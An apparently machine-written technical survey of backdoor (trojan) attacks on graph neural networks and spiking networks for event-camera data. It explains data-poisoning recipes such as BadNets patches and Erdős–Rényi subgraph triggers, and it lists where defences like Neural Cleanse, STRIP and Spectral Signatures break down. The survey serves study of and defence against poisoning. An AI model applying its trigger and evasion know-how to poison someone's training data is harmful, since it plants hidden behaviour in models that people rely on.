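# Backdoor attacks on graph data and event-camera data

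## How backdoors work, and what graphs and event streams are

In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a machine-learning model's training so that the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but returns an answer of the attacker's choosing when an input carries a particular pattern. The hidden behaviour is the backdoor, the pattern or change that activates it is the trigger, and the answer the attacker wants is the target class. A backdoor is also called a "trojan". The attacker picks the trigger in advance and trains the model to respond to it. To make an adversarial example, an attacker instead exploits an error that a model trained without tampering already makes, and has to search for a perturbation of the input that causes the model to misclassify it.

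Researchers first developed the attack on images in 2017 and have since extended it to other kinds of data, including graphs and event-camera recordings. A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them, and can represent a social network or a molecule. Event cameras record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures at a fixed rate. Graph neural networks (GNNs) process graphs, while spiking neural networks (SNNs), whose units emit brief pulses, usually process event recordings. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, described their attack on GNNs as the first of its kind. Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Sneaky Spikes*, knew of only one earlier study of backdoors in SNNs. Both groups based their attacks on the image attack.

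### The image case

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described what became the standard case. They started with a convolutional network that classified MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 99.5% accuracy. They copied a random fraction of the training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy (which is dark in every original image), relabelled the copies and added them to the training set. After training on this mixture, the network's error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above the original network's. When the bright pixel was present, the network failed to give the attacker's label in at most 0.09% of cases. These are the worst figures from 90 runs, one for each combination of true digit and false label.

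The same attack worked on photographs of American street signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and Gu and colleagues labelled the stickered stop signs "speed limit" in the training data. All three backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They averaged between 87.1% and 90.2% accuracy on clean signs, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

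Why the model learns the link between patch and label is easiest to see from the quantity that training minimises. Let $f_\theta$ be the model with weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss (a number that grows as the prediction departs from the label), and $y_t$ the target class. As Abad and colleagues write it, training on a mixture of $n$ clean and $m$ poisoned samples amounts to

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\hat{x}_j),\,y_t\big).$$

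The sum over clean samples $x_i$ with their true labels $y_i$ keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs. The sum over poisoned samples $\hat{x}_j$, which carry the trigger, trains it to output $y_t$. The model must classify a stop sign without a sticker as "stop" and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", and the sticker is the only feature that lets it do both. The attacker does not need to change the loss function, because a victim who runs ordinary training on the mixed dataset unknowingly minimises this same expression.

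Gu and colleagues found traces of the backdoor inside their networks. The digit classifier had developed filters in its first layer that served only to detect the bright pixels. The sign classifier had no such filters, but its last convolutional layer contained three groups of neurons that activated only when the sticker was present.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

Gu and colleagues changed the labels of the images they altered, which makes theirs a dirty-label attack. Because the label is wrong, only the trigger points to the target class, making it what *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on trigger design, calls a "strong discriminative shortcut". The wrong labels can also expose the attack. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 trustworthy images, then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned,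 by how badly each image fitted its label. Anyone who checked the 300 worst-fitting images would have found about 20 of the poisoned ones, plainly mislabelled.

A clean-label attack leaves every label unchanged, usually by adding the trigger only to samples that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues showed that this fails with a plain patch. At a poisoning rate of 25%, only one class in their experiment passed 50% attack success. A picture labelled "bird" is easy to classify from the bird itself, so the model can learn to classify it without using the patch. They therefore made the poisoned images harder to classify before adding the trigger, either by using a generative model to blend each image slightly towards another class or by adding a small adversarial perturbation computed against a separate model. The bird still looks like a bird to a person, but its ordinary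 features are less useful for training, so the model relies more on the trigger.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that, in the image literature, clean-label attacks generally need more poisoned data and succeed less often than attacks that change labels. But *Narcissus* (2022) presents a clean-label attack on images that alters only 0.05% of the training set. The difficulty that Turner and colleagues identified applies to any kind of data, because a clean-label sample's real content already matches its label, so the trigger has to be easier to learn than that content.

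### Measuring an attack

Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test inputs without a trigger, and it means most beside the accuracy of an honest model that had the same training. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. If $g$ is the function that adds the trigger, the definition Turner and colleagues use reads

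$$\mathrm{ASR}=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,f_\theta(g(x))=y_t \;\big|\; y\neq y_t\,\big].$$

Not every definition of ASR includes the condition $y\neq y_t$. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes ASR over all test inputs, including those that already belong to the target class. A perfectly accurate model that ignores the trigger has an ASR of zero with the condition. Without it, the same model has an ASR of 10% on a test set with ten equal classes and 50% on one with two. The difference is especially large for graphs, where two-class datasets are common. An unconditional ASR of 60% on two balanced classes can correspond to a conditional ASR of only 20%.

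The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered. Papers on clean-label attacks often give the share of the target class instead, because these attacks alter only that class. The attack in *Narcissus* alters 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the training set. In *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026), which uses event-camera recordings, altering 10% of the target class in a dataset of digits means altering 592 of 60,000 training samples, or about 1%. Altering 50% of the target class in a much smaller dataset of gestures means altering 48 of 1,176, or about 4%.

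The poisoning rate matters because it determines how much of the training data the attacker must poison. In the digit experiment of Gu and colleagues, a larger share of poisoned images made the backdoor more reliable and the model slightly worse on clean digits. They reported success with poisoned images making up 10% of the training set, a high rate by later standards. In the same year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reported success rates above 90% with only a small number of injected samples.

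### Three kinds of attacker

How alarming a success rate is depends on what the attacker had to control to achieve it. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three situations, in which the victim relies on someone else for the data, the training or the finished model.

A data supplier can alter only the training samples. The victim chooses the architecture, trains the model and deploys it. Zhang and colleagues consider this attacker for graphs, where a company gathers training graphs from its users and some of those users may be malicious. Riaño and colleagues restrict the data supplier further by forbidding any change to the labels. The victim can use any defense against a data supplier, including inspecting and cleaning the dataset before training.

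An attacker hired to train a model receives the victim's data and a description of the network, and returns trained weights. The attacker cannot change the architecture without the victim noticing, but can add samples, relabel them, change the loss function or the learning rate, or set weights by hand. In Gu and colleagues' version, the victim tests the returned model on data the trainer has never seen and accepts it if its accuracy reaches an agreed level. The attacker designs the backdoored model to pass this test. Abad and colleagues assume the same attacker for spiking networks, with a client who owns a dataset but lacks the hardware to train on it. The client never sees the poisoned samples but can still modify the returned model, for instance by training it further on clean data.

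A supplier of finished models controls everything up to the moment of use. The victim either downloads a trained network and adapts it, or sends queries to it over the internet. Gu and colleagues tested the download case by retraining the final layers of their backdoored classifier of American signs on clean Swedish signs. The adapted network had 74.9% accuracy on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. An unpoisoned network adapted the same way fell only from 72.7% to 70.2% when the trigger was added, so most of the damage came from the backdoor rather than from the sticker covering part of the sign. Running the trigger on an unpoisoned model is a useful control in any study of backdoors. A victim with only query access is worst off, and can do little beyond filtering or altering inputs before they reach the model.

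Li and colleagues point out that a hired trainer or a model supplier can do anything a data supplier can, and that a defence that needs only the finished model also works for a victim who holds the training data. An attack that needs only poisoned data is therefore a stronger result than one that has the same success rate but requires control of the training.

### Graphs and graph neural networks

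A neural network receives a graph with $n$ nodes as two matrices. The adjacency matrix $A$ is $n \times n$, with $A_{ij}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and $0$ otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row for each node, containing $d$ numbers that describe it. In Cora, a citation network often used as a test case, the 2,708 nodes are scientific papers, the 5,429 edges are citations, and each paper's features record which of 1,433 words occur in it.

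A GNN computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours, and it does so in layers. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, gave the general scheme its name, message passing. In each layer every node collects a message from each neighbour, adds the messages up and uses the sum to update its own representation. The best-known instance is the graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Written out for a single node $v$, one of its layers is

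$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\sigma\Bigg(\sum_{w\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v\,d_w}}\;h_w^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\Bigg).$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the representation of $v$ after $l$ layers, where $h_v^{(0)}$ is its features, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of trained weights, the same for all nodes, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. $d_v$ is the number of edges at $v$ plus one, because the layer treats each node as its own neighbour. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_v d_w}$ keeps nodes with many edges from dominating the others.

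With one layer, a node's output depends on its immediate neighbours, with two layers also on their neighbours, and with $K$ layers on everything within $K$ steps. A change at one node can therefore alter the output for nodes up to $K$ steps away, but no further. Averaging over neighbours helps most when linked nodes resemble each other, which is called homophily. Papers mostly cite others on the same subject, which is part of why the method works well on citation networks.

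What happens after the last layer depends on the task, and so does what counts as a "sample" for an attacker.

- In node classification the network predicts a label for each node, such as the field of a paper. There is often a single large graph, with labels for only a few of its nodes. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per class in Cora. A sample is a node, and poisoned and clean samples sit in the same graph and may be neighbours.
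- In graph classification the network predicts one label for a whole graph. Zhang and colleagues represent a Twitter account by the graph of the account, its followers and the accounts it follows, and the task is to say whether the account is fake. A final step, the readout, combines all node representations into one vector. A sample is a whole graph, which makes this the closest relative of image classification.
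- In link prediction the network takes a pair of nodes and predicts whether an edge joins them, or should. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of backdoors in GNNs, describe the closely related task of edge classification, in which a classifier receives the representations of both end nodes along with any features of the edge. A sample is a pair of nodes.

The two-part loss applies to all three tasks if "sample" is defined appropriately for each. In node classification, however, the two sums are less separate, because an edge that the attacker adds at a poisoned node also changes the representations of nearby clean nodes, and therefore the part of the loss meant to cover clean data.

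### Event streams and spiking networks

Each pixel of an event camera works independently and records an event only when the brightness it measures changes. An event is a record $(x, y, t, p)$ of the pixel's position $x$ and $y$, the time $t$ and the polarity $p$, which is $+1$ if the brightness rose and $-1$ if it fell. A still camera facing a still scene produces almost no events, while a moving hand produces a dense stream of them along its edges.

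An irregular stream is hard to feed into a network, so engineers first divide the recording into $T$ consecutive intervals, called time bins or frames. For each bin, they count the events at each pixel, separately for the two polarities. This gives an array of $T \times 2 \times H \times W$ numbers, where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the sensor in pixels. Riaño and colleagues use 16 bins, so a recording from a 128-by-128-pixel sensor becomes $16 \times 2 \times 128 \times 128 = 524{,}288$ counts, most of which are typically zero.

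Adding up all the bins gives the rate frame. If $E[\tau]$ is the slice of the array for bin $\tau$, then

$$R=\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}E[\tau].$$

The rate frame gives the number of events at each pixel and polarity over the whole recording. It looks much like a picture, which makes it convenient to inspect. But it discards the timing, so two recordings with the same events in a different order have the same rate frame.

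A spiking network does respond to the order. Its usual building block is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps an internal value, the membrane potential, from one time bin to the next. With $I[\tau]$ for the neuron's input in bin $\tau$, the neuron follows three equations:

$$U[\tau]=\beta\,V[\tau-1]+I[\tau],$$

$$S[\tau]=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } U[\tau]\ge V_{\text{th}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

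$$V[\tau]=U[\tau]\,(1-S[\tau])+V_{\text{reset}}\,S[\tau].$$

The neuron multiplies the potential left over from the previous bin, $V[\tau-1]$, by the leak factor $\beta$, which is between 0 and 1, and adds the new input. If the sum $U[\tau]$ reaches the threshold $V_{\text{th}}$, the neuron emits a spike, $S[\tau]=1$, and its potential drops to $V_{\text{reset}}$. Otherwise it emits nothing and carries the potential forward.

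Because of the leak, whether a neuron fires depends on when its inputs arrive, even if their total is the same. Suppose a neuron with $\beta=0.5$, $V_{\text{th}}=1$ and $V_{\text{reset}}=0$ receives two inputs of 0.8. If they arrive in consecutive bins, the potential is 0.8 after the first and $0.4+0.8=1.2$ at the second, so the neuron fires. If two empty bins lie between them, the first input has decayed to 0.1 by the time the second arrives, so the potential reaches only 0.9 and the neuron does not fire.

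The firing rule jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so its slope is undefined there and zero everywhere else. Backpropagation uses slopes to adjust a network's weights, so it can't train the network through this rule. Engineers therefore keep the hard jump when the network runs, but during the backward pass of training they replace its slope with that of a smooth curve. This substitute slope is called a surrogate gradient.

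Four datasets recur in work on backdoors in event-camera data:

- N-MNIST is an event-camera version of the MNIST digits, with 10 classes, 34 by 34 pixels, and 60,000 training and 10,000 test recordings.
- CIFAR10-DVS is an event-camera version of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 10 classes and 128 by 128 pixels; Riaño and colleagues split it into 9,000 training and 1,000 test recordings.
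- DVS128-Gesture contains recordings of people making hand and arm gestures, with 11 classes, 128 by 128 pixels, and 1,176 training and 288 test recordings.
- N-Caltech101 is an event-camera version of Caltech101, a set of photographs of objects in 101 categories.

### What differs from images

The patch in the corner works because all the images that go into a classifier have the same size and every pixel has a fixed position, so a corner is the same place in each image. Graphs vary in size. Those in the Twitter dataset of Zhang and colleagues average 63 nodes and those in their Bitcoin dataset fewer than 12, and individual graphs vary around those averages. The numbering of the nodes is also arbitrary, and Gilmer and colleagues require the readout to give the same result however the nodes are shuffled, so "bottom right" has no meaning in a graph. An attacker has to use something that a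 GNN can recognise wherever it occurs, such as a small subgraph with an unusual pattern of links, or particular values in the node features. Image defences that look for one small patch in one fixed place are poorly suited to graphs for the same reason.

Changes to a graph also spread. Attaching a node changes the weights in the layer formula for every node it links to, whereas altering a pixel leaves the other pixels unchanged. Suppose a node $v$ has three neighbours, so that $d_v=4$ and $v$ gives its own features a weight of $1/4$. If an attacker attaches one new node that has no other links, $d_v$ rises to 5 and the weight of $v$'s own features falls to $1/5$. The new node, with a count of 2, enters with a weight of $1/\sqrt{5\times2}$, about 0.32. A single attached node can therefore have more weight in the first layer of a graph convolutional network than the features of the node it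 attaches to. In the next layer, the change reaches $v$'s other neighbours. This lets the attacker influence nodes whose own features he cannot edit, but it also makes it harder to leave the rest of the graph undisturbed.

Event data keeps the pixel grid, so an attacker can still place a patch in a corner, but has far fewer pixel values to choose from. A colour image offers 256 levels in each of three channels, enough to blend a faint trigger into the picture. Abad and colleagues store only whether each polarity occurred at a pixel in a given bin, which leaves four possible values: neither, a rise, a fall, or both. Riaño and colleagues store event counts, which allow somewhat more values, although most counts are small. Event data also has a time axis. A trigger can appear in only one bin, or move across the sensor from bin to bin as a real object would. It can even consist only of a change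 in when events happen, which leaves the rate frame unchanged.

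## Backdoor defences built for images and what each assumes

Six defences that researchers later tried on graphs or event data were designed for image classifiers and published in 2018 or 2019. Each relies on a side effect of the image backdoors of that time, and therefore assumes something about the trigger, the data or the network.

The defences also differ in what the victim must have. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures examine the training data, so they can't help someone who receives only a finished model. Neural Cleanse, ABS and Fine-Pruning need the model and some clean samples. STRIP needs a few clean samples and the model's predictions, and it runs while the model is in use.

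### Finding poisoned training samples

A backdoored network classifies both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with the attacker's sticker as speed-limit signs. It recognises the first by the features of speed-limit signs, but the second by the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that this difference should be visible in the activations, the numbers that the network's neurons output.

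The defender trains a network on the suspect dataset and records the activations of the last hidden layer for every training sample. For each label, the defender compresses the activations to about ten numbers per sample and splits the samples into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The defender needs no trusted data. But k-means returns two clusters even when all the samples with a label are clean, so the defender needs a further test to decide whether one of them is poisoned.

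The best test Chen and colleagues tried was to train a new network without one cluster and then have it classify that cluster. The network mostly gives clean samples the label they already have and poisoned samples the label of the class they came from. The score is the number of samples that keep their label divided by the number that get the most common other label, and a score below 1 marks the cluster as poisoned. For the digit 0, a poisoned cluster scored 0.01 and a cluster from clean data scored 15.18. Comparing cluster sizes takes less computation. When 15% of a digit class was poisoned, the clusters held 15% and 85% of the samples, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30% to 70%. A third test, the silhouette score, measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was less reliable, as a class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

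With 10% of each MNIST class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean samples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%. The separation therefore comes from what the network has learned and need not exist in the images.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also started from the activations of a late layer but gave each sample a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. Let $r_i$ be the representation of sample $i$ in a class, $\bar r$ the mean over the class, and $v$ the direction of unit length along which the representations vary most. The outlier score is

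$$\tau_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender has to assume an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples. In each class, the defender removes the highest-scoring samples, one and a half times as many as that limit, and then retrains the network from scratch.

The method works if $v$ points from the clean samples towards the poisoned ones. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the mean representations of the two groups. The covariance matrix of the whole class, which describes how much its representations vary in each direction, is then

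$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}}+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The first two terms are the ordinary variation within each group. The third is the variation along the line between the two means, and if it is large enough, $v$ lies close to that line. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the groups, apart from a small share of errors, if

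$$\|\Delta\|^2\ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. With 10% of the class poisoned, the means have to be at least 7.7$\sigma$ apart for this guarantee. With 1% poisoned, they have to be 24.5$\sigma$ apart. The method can succeed with a smaller gap, but the formula shows why a low poisoning rate helps the attacker.

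On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added mislabelled images with a small trigger, sometimes a single pixel, to a target class of 5,000 images. In one experiment, they added 500 images to the bird class. The removal step left 7 of them, and retraining cut the ASR from 89.8% to 1.5%. A network trained on clean data classified 1.2% of the same triggered images as birds. With 250 added images, the initial ASR was lower, at 74.2%, and the removal step left 57 of them, but retraining still cut the ASR to 2.0%.

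Both methods assume that poisoned and clean samples have separable features inside the network. Chen and colleagues suggested that they usually do because a poisoned sample resembles its source class, which the network already has to distinguish from the target class. This reasoning does not cover clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned samples belong to the target class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of Spectral Signatures on 800 images, including 100 poisoned ones whose representations lay close to those of the target class. The defence flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of them were poisoned, even though the defence was told which class to search.

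Activation Clustering has similar limits. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case where the representations do not separate well. Tran and colleagues removed most of their one-pixel poison on the same dataset, so a small trigger does not by itself defeat every feature-based method. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied the silhouette test to patterns that act as triggers in unpoisoned models, and the scores for sets with and without these patterns overlapped. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from models that several parties train together, nonetheless still describes Spectral Signatures.

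### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Making a clean model classify an arbitrary picture as a stop sign takes many changed pixels, but a small trigger patch is enough in a model backdoored to produce that label. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to find the target class and an approximate trigger without knowing either in advance.

For each class $y$, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to $y$. The patch has a pattern $\delta$, which contains colours, and a mask $m$, which contains a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applied to an image $x$, it gives

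$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\delta,$$

so a mask value of 0 leaves a pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it. The defender finds $m$ and $\delta$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

over a set of clean images. The first term rewards a patch that produces class $y$. The second penalises the size of the mask, $\|m\|_1$, which is the sum of its values. During the search, the defender adjusts the weight $\lambda$ so that the patch works on more than 99% of the images.

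The result is one mask size per class, and the question is whether any of them is unusually small. Wang and colleagues measured this with the median absolute deviation (MAD). To compute it, the defender takes the median mask size, lists how far each class lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. For a class with mask size $s$, the anomaly index is

$$\text{index}=\frac{|s-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}.$$

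The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Suppose the median mask size is 100, the MAD is 10, and one class needs a mask of only 20. Its index is $80/(1.4826\times10)$, or about 5.4, which is above the threshold of 2, so the defender flags the class as a target. A class with a mask of 180 would have the same index, but the defender ignores it because only unusually small masks suggest a backdoor.

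In tests on digits, traffic signs and faces, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and the matching clean models stayed below 2. The method also flagged some innocent classes, including 23 of the 1,283 in a face-recognition model. The patches it recovered were often smaller than the real triggers. On MNIST, the recovered mask had a size of 12, while the attacker's white square had a size of 16. To repair a model, Wang and colleagues added the recovered patch to a fifth of a small clean dataset, kept the correct labels and trained for one more pass. In all six models, this lowered the ASR from at least 97% to at most 6.7%.

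The calculation assumes that the trigger is small and works on any input, and that most classes are unaffected. On the 32-by-32-pixel traffic sign images, the index fell below the threshold once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels. It also became unreliable when the attacker gave more than 8 of the 43 classes their own triggers. Finding a trigger that works only on inputs from one source class requires a separate search for every pair of classes.

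The index also works only with more than two classes, which matters for graphs. With two classes, the median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so the MAD equals the distance from either mask size to the median. The index is then $1/1.4826$, about 0.67, however small one of the masks is, so the defender never flags either class.

*ABS*, short for artificial brain stimulation (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), assumes that a backdoor leaves at least one neuron that can push almost any input towards the target class. The defender runs a clean input through the network up to a chosen layer, replaces one neuron's output with a range of higher values, then runs the remaining layers. A neuron is suspicious if raising its output sharply increases the score of one class for inputs from many different classes. Real images may be unable to produce such a high value, so the defender then searches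 for a small input pattern that does activate the neuron. If that pattern also sends clean images to the suspected class, the defender flags the model. In tests on 177 backdoored and 144 clean image models, Liu, Lee and colleagues reported detection rates above 90% in most settings, using one clean image per class.

Gu and colleagues found neurons in their sign classifier that detect the trigger sticker, which makes the assumption plausible. ABS also depends on neurons whose output a defender can raise gradually. Image networks usually use the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as their activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged, so its output has no upper limit. But a spiking neuron outputs only 0 or 1 in each time bin. Abad and colleagues therefore warn that defences relying on ordinary activation functions may not transfer directly to spiking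 networks.

### Checking inputs while the model runs

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the trigger, as is usual, is a patch that works on every image, so it should keep working when another image is laid over it. The defender makes $N$ copies of an incoming image, blends each with a different clean image and gives the blends to the model. If the incoming image contains a trigger, the model keeps returning the target class with high confidence, whereas without one its predictions become uncertain.

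The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If $p_{n,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for blend $n$, the score of the incoming image is

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c}p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c},$$

and a low score indicates a trigger. The formula averages the uncertainty of the individual predictions and does not measure how much they differ from each other. A model that gave a different answer for every blend, each with full confidence, would also score zero.

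The defender sets the threshold from clean images alone, for instance at the value below which 1% of them fall, which accepts a 1% false-alarm rate. On CIFAR-10, with $N=100$, Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, and no triggered image passed at this threshold. On MNIST with a small square trigger, 1.85% of triggered images passed. STRIP also detected a large trigger, a semi-transparent cartoon figure that covered the whole image. Neural Cleanse has trouble with triggers of this kind.

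A trigger that works only for some source classes is harder to detect, because blending in an image from another class can weaken its effect. The entropies of triggered images still looked different from those of clean ones, but a defender without triggered examples would not know where to set the threshold. An attacker can also train the model to give random answers to blended triggered images. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the two sets of entropies looked alike and the ASR stayed at 99.95%. But the entropy of clean images became abnormally high, which a defender could notice. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports another failure, for a backdoor built into the network's architecture, but the test used only 20 images.

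STRIP assumes that inputs can be blended and that the trigger survives blending. Two images of the same size can be averaged pixel by pixel, but there is no obvious way to average two graphs that have different numbers of nodes in no fixed order.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) proposed a repair that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target class. The defender runs clean data through the model and ranks the neurons of a late layer by their average activation. Neurons that stay dormant contribute little to ordinary predictions and may serve the backdoor. The defender removes them one by one, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls to a chosen limit, and then trains the remaining network further on clean data. In the best cases, this reduced the ASR to 0% while lowering clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage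 points.

Pruning and retraining each cover a weakness of the other. Retraining on clean data hardly changes a dormant ReLU neuron, because its output and slope are both zero on that data, so backpropagation produces no gradient for its weights. When Wang and colleagues retrained models for one pass over clean data, four with *BadNets*-style backdoors still had an ASR of at least 93%, while the ASR fell to 11% and 0% in two models whose attackers had tuned a few chosen neurons. Pruning alone fails if the attacker places the backdoor in neurons that clean data also activates, but retraining can alter those neurons because they are active.

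Backdoor neurons and useful neurons may overlap so much that pruning the backdoor also lowers the model's accuracy. When Wang and colleagues applied Fine-Pruning to their traffic-sign model, its accuracy dropped rapidly. Their own pruning method, which used the recovered trigger to choose neurons, had to remove about 30% of one layer to bring the ASR close to zero, and accuracy fell by 5 percentage points. It had to remove that many even though the top 1% of those neurons were enough to operate the backdoor. ABS can still succeed here because it needs only one influential neuron, whereas pruning has to disable all the redundant ones.

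### The assumptions side by side

Graphs and event data make different assumptions of these defences less reliable. Preparing the data can also remove evidence of the attack. For example, Riaño and colleagues call defences that add up all time bins "blind by construction" to their timing triggers.

| Assumption | Defence that depends on it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A small, fixed trigger | Neural Cleanse; STRIP needs it fixed but not small | A large trigger (Neural Cleanse), or one that works only for some source classes |
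| Inputs that can be blended | STRIP | Inputs with no shared grid, or a trigger that blending destroys |
| Separable features | Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures | Poisoned samples whose representations resemble clean samples of the target class |
| Dormant neurons | Fine-Pruning | A backdoor that shares its neurons with ordinary predictions |
| ReLU-like activations | ABS | Neurons that output only 0 or 1 |

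## Fixed triggers in graphs: subgraphs, node features and links

The first backdoor attack on GNNs, by Zhang and colleagues, used a small subgraph as the trigger, where image attacks use a patch. They chose one subgraph in advance and put it into every poisoned graph. Later attacks changed the subgraph's position or shape, or replaced it with altered node features or an added node. Most of this work dates from 2021 to 2024. Attacks that use a trained trigger generator have since become the standard of comparison, and *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) treats three of them as the state of the art.

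### A random subgraph as the trigger

Zhang and colleagues attacked graph classification with an attacker who needs access only to the training data. The attacker first generates a trigger subgraph with $t$ nodes. In each graph to be poisoned, he picks $t$ nodes at random and matches each to one trigger node. He then replaces all edges among the picked nodes with the trigger's edges and changes the graph's label to the target class. Edges between the picked nodes and the rest of the graph stay the same. The victim trains a GNN on the dataset as usual. To activate the backdoor, the attacker inserts the same subgraph into a new graph in the same way.

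The trigger's density $\rho$ is the share of its node pairs that have an edge between them. If the trigger has $e$ edges, then

$$\rho=\frac{2e}{t(t-1)}.$$

Five nodes form 10 pairs, so a 5-node trigger with a density of 0.8 has 8 of the 10 possible edges. Inserting it adds or removes at most 10 edges, however large the graph is.

Zhang and colleagues generated the trigger subgraph with the Erdős–Rényi model, which gives each pair of nodes an edge with probability $p$, independently of the other pairs. They set $p$ to the density they wanted, so a trigger has that density only on average. With five nodes and $p=0.8$, the model produces exactly 8 of the 10 possible edges about 30% of the time. They didn't use a subgraph with an edge between every pair of nodes because, although it would be very distinctive, a defender could search for it.

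They also generated triggers with two models that imitate real networks. The small-world model starts with nodes in a ring, each linked to its nearest neighbours, then moves some of the edges at random. The preferential-attachment model adds nodes one at a time and tends to link them to nodes that already have many edges. At a density of 0.4, triggers from both models had lower success rates than Erdős–Rényi triggers, probably because they look more like ordinary parts of the graphs.

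In the main experiments, the trigger had a density of 0.8 and a fifth as many nodes as the average graph. The attacker poisoned 5% of the training graphs, or about 49 of 987 on Twitter. The third dataset, COLLAB, represents each researcher by a graph of collaborators, and the task is to predict which of three fields of physics the researcher works in. The results below are for the graph isomorphism network (GIN), a common GNN for graph classification.

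| Dataset | Nodes in trigger | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | ASR | Target-class answers from the unpoisoned model when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 3 | 73% | 70% | 78% | 51% |
| Twitter | 13 | 71% | 69% | 82% | 24% |
| COLLAB | 15 | 78% | 75% | 75% | 52% |

The last column is a control showing how much of the ASR comes from the backdoor. On Twitter, poisoning raised the share of target-class answers by 58 percentage points. On COLLAB it raised the share by only 23 points, because the unpoisoned model already gave the target class for half of the triggered graphs. The target class has the most training graphs in COLLAB, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model tended to predict this class when it was wrong.

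The ASR rose with the trigger's size, its density and the poisoning rate. On the Twitter graphs, a trigger with 30% as many nodes as the average graph achieved an ASR of 90%, and clean accuracy fell by three percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also deleted edges from these graphs to vary their average density between 0.1 and 0.5, and used a trigger with a density of 0.3. The ASR tended to fall as the graphs became denser, with an additional dip where their density equalled the trigger's.

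The exact arrangement of edges made little difference. When Zhang and colleagues generated a new random subgraph of the same size and density for every graph, the ASR on Twitter was 81%, compared with 82% for a single fixed trigger. The model had apparently learned to recognise a type of structure. The node features may also have provided part of the signal, because each node's only feature in these datasets was its number of edges, which changes when the attacker rewires the node.

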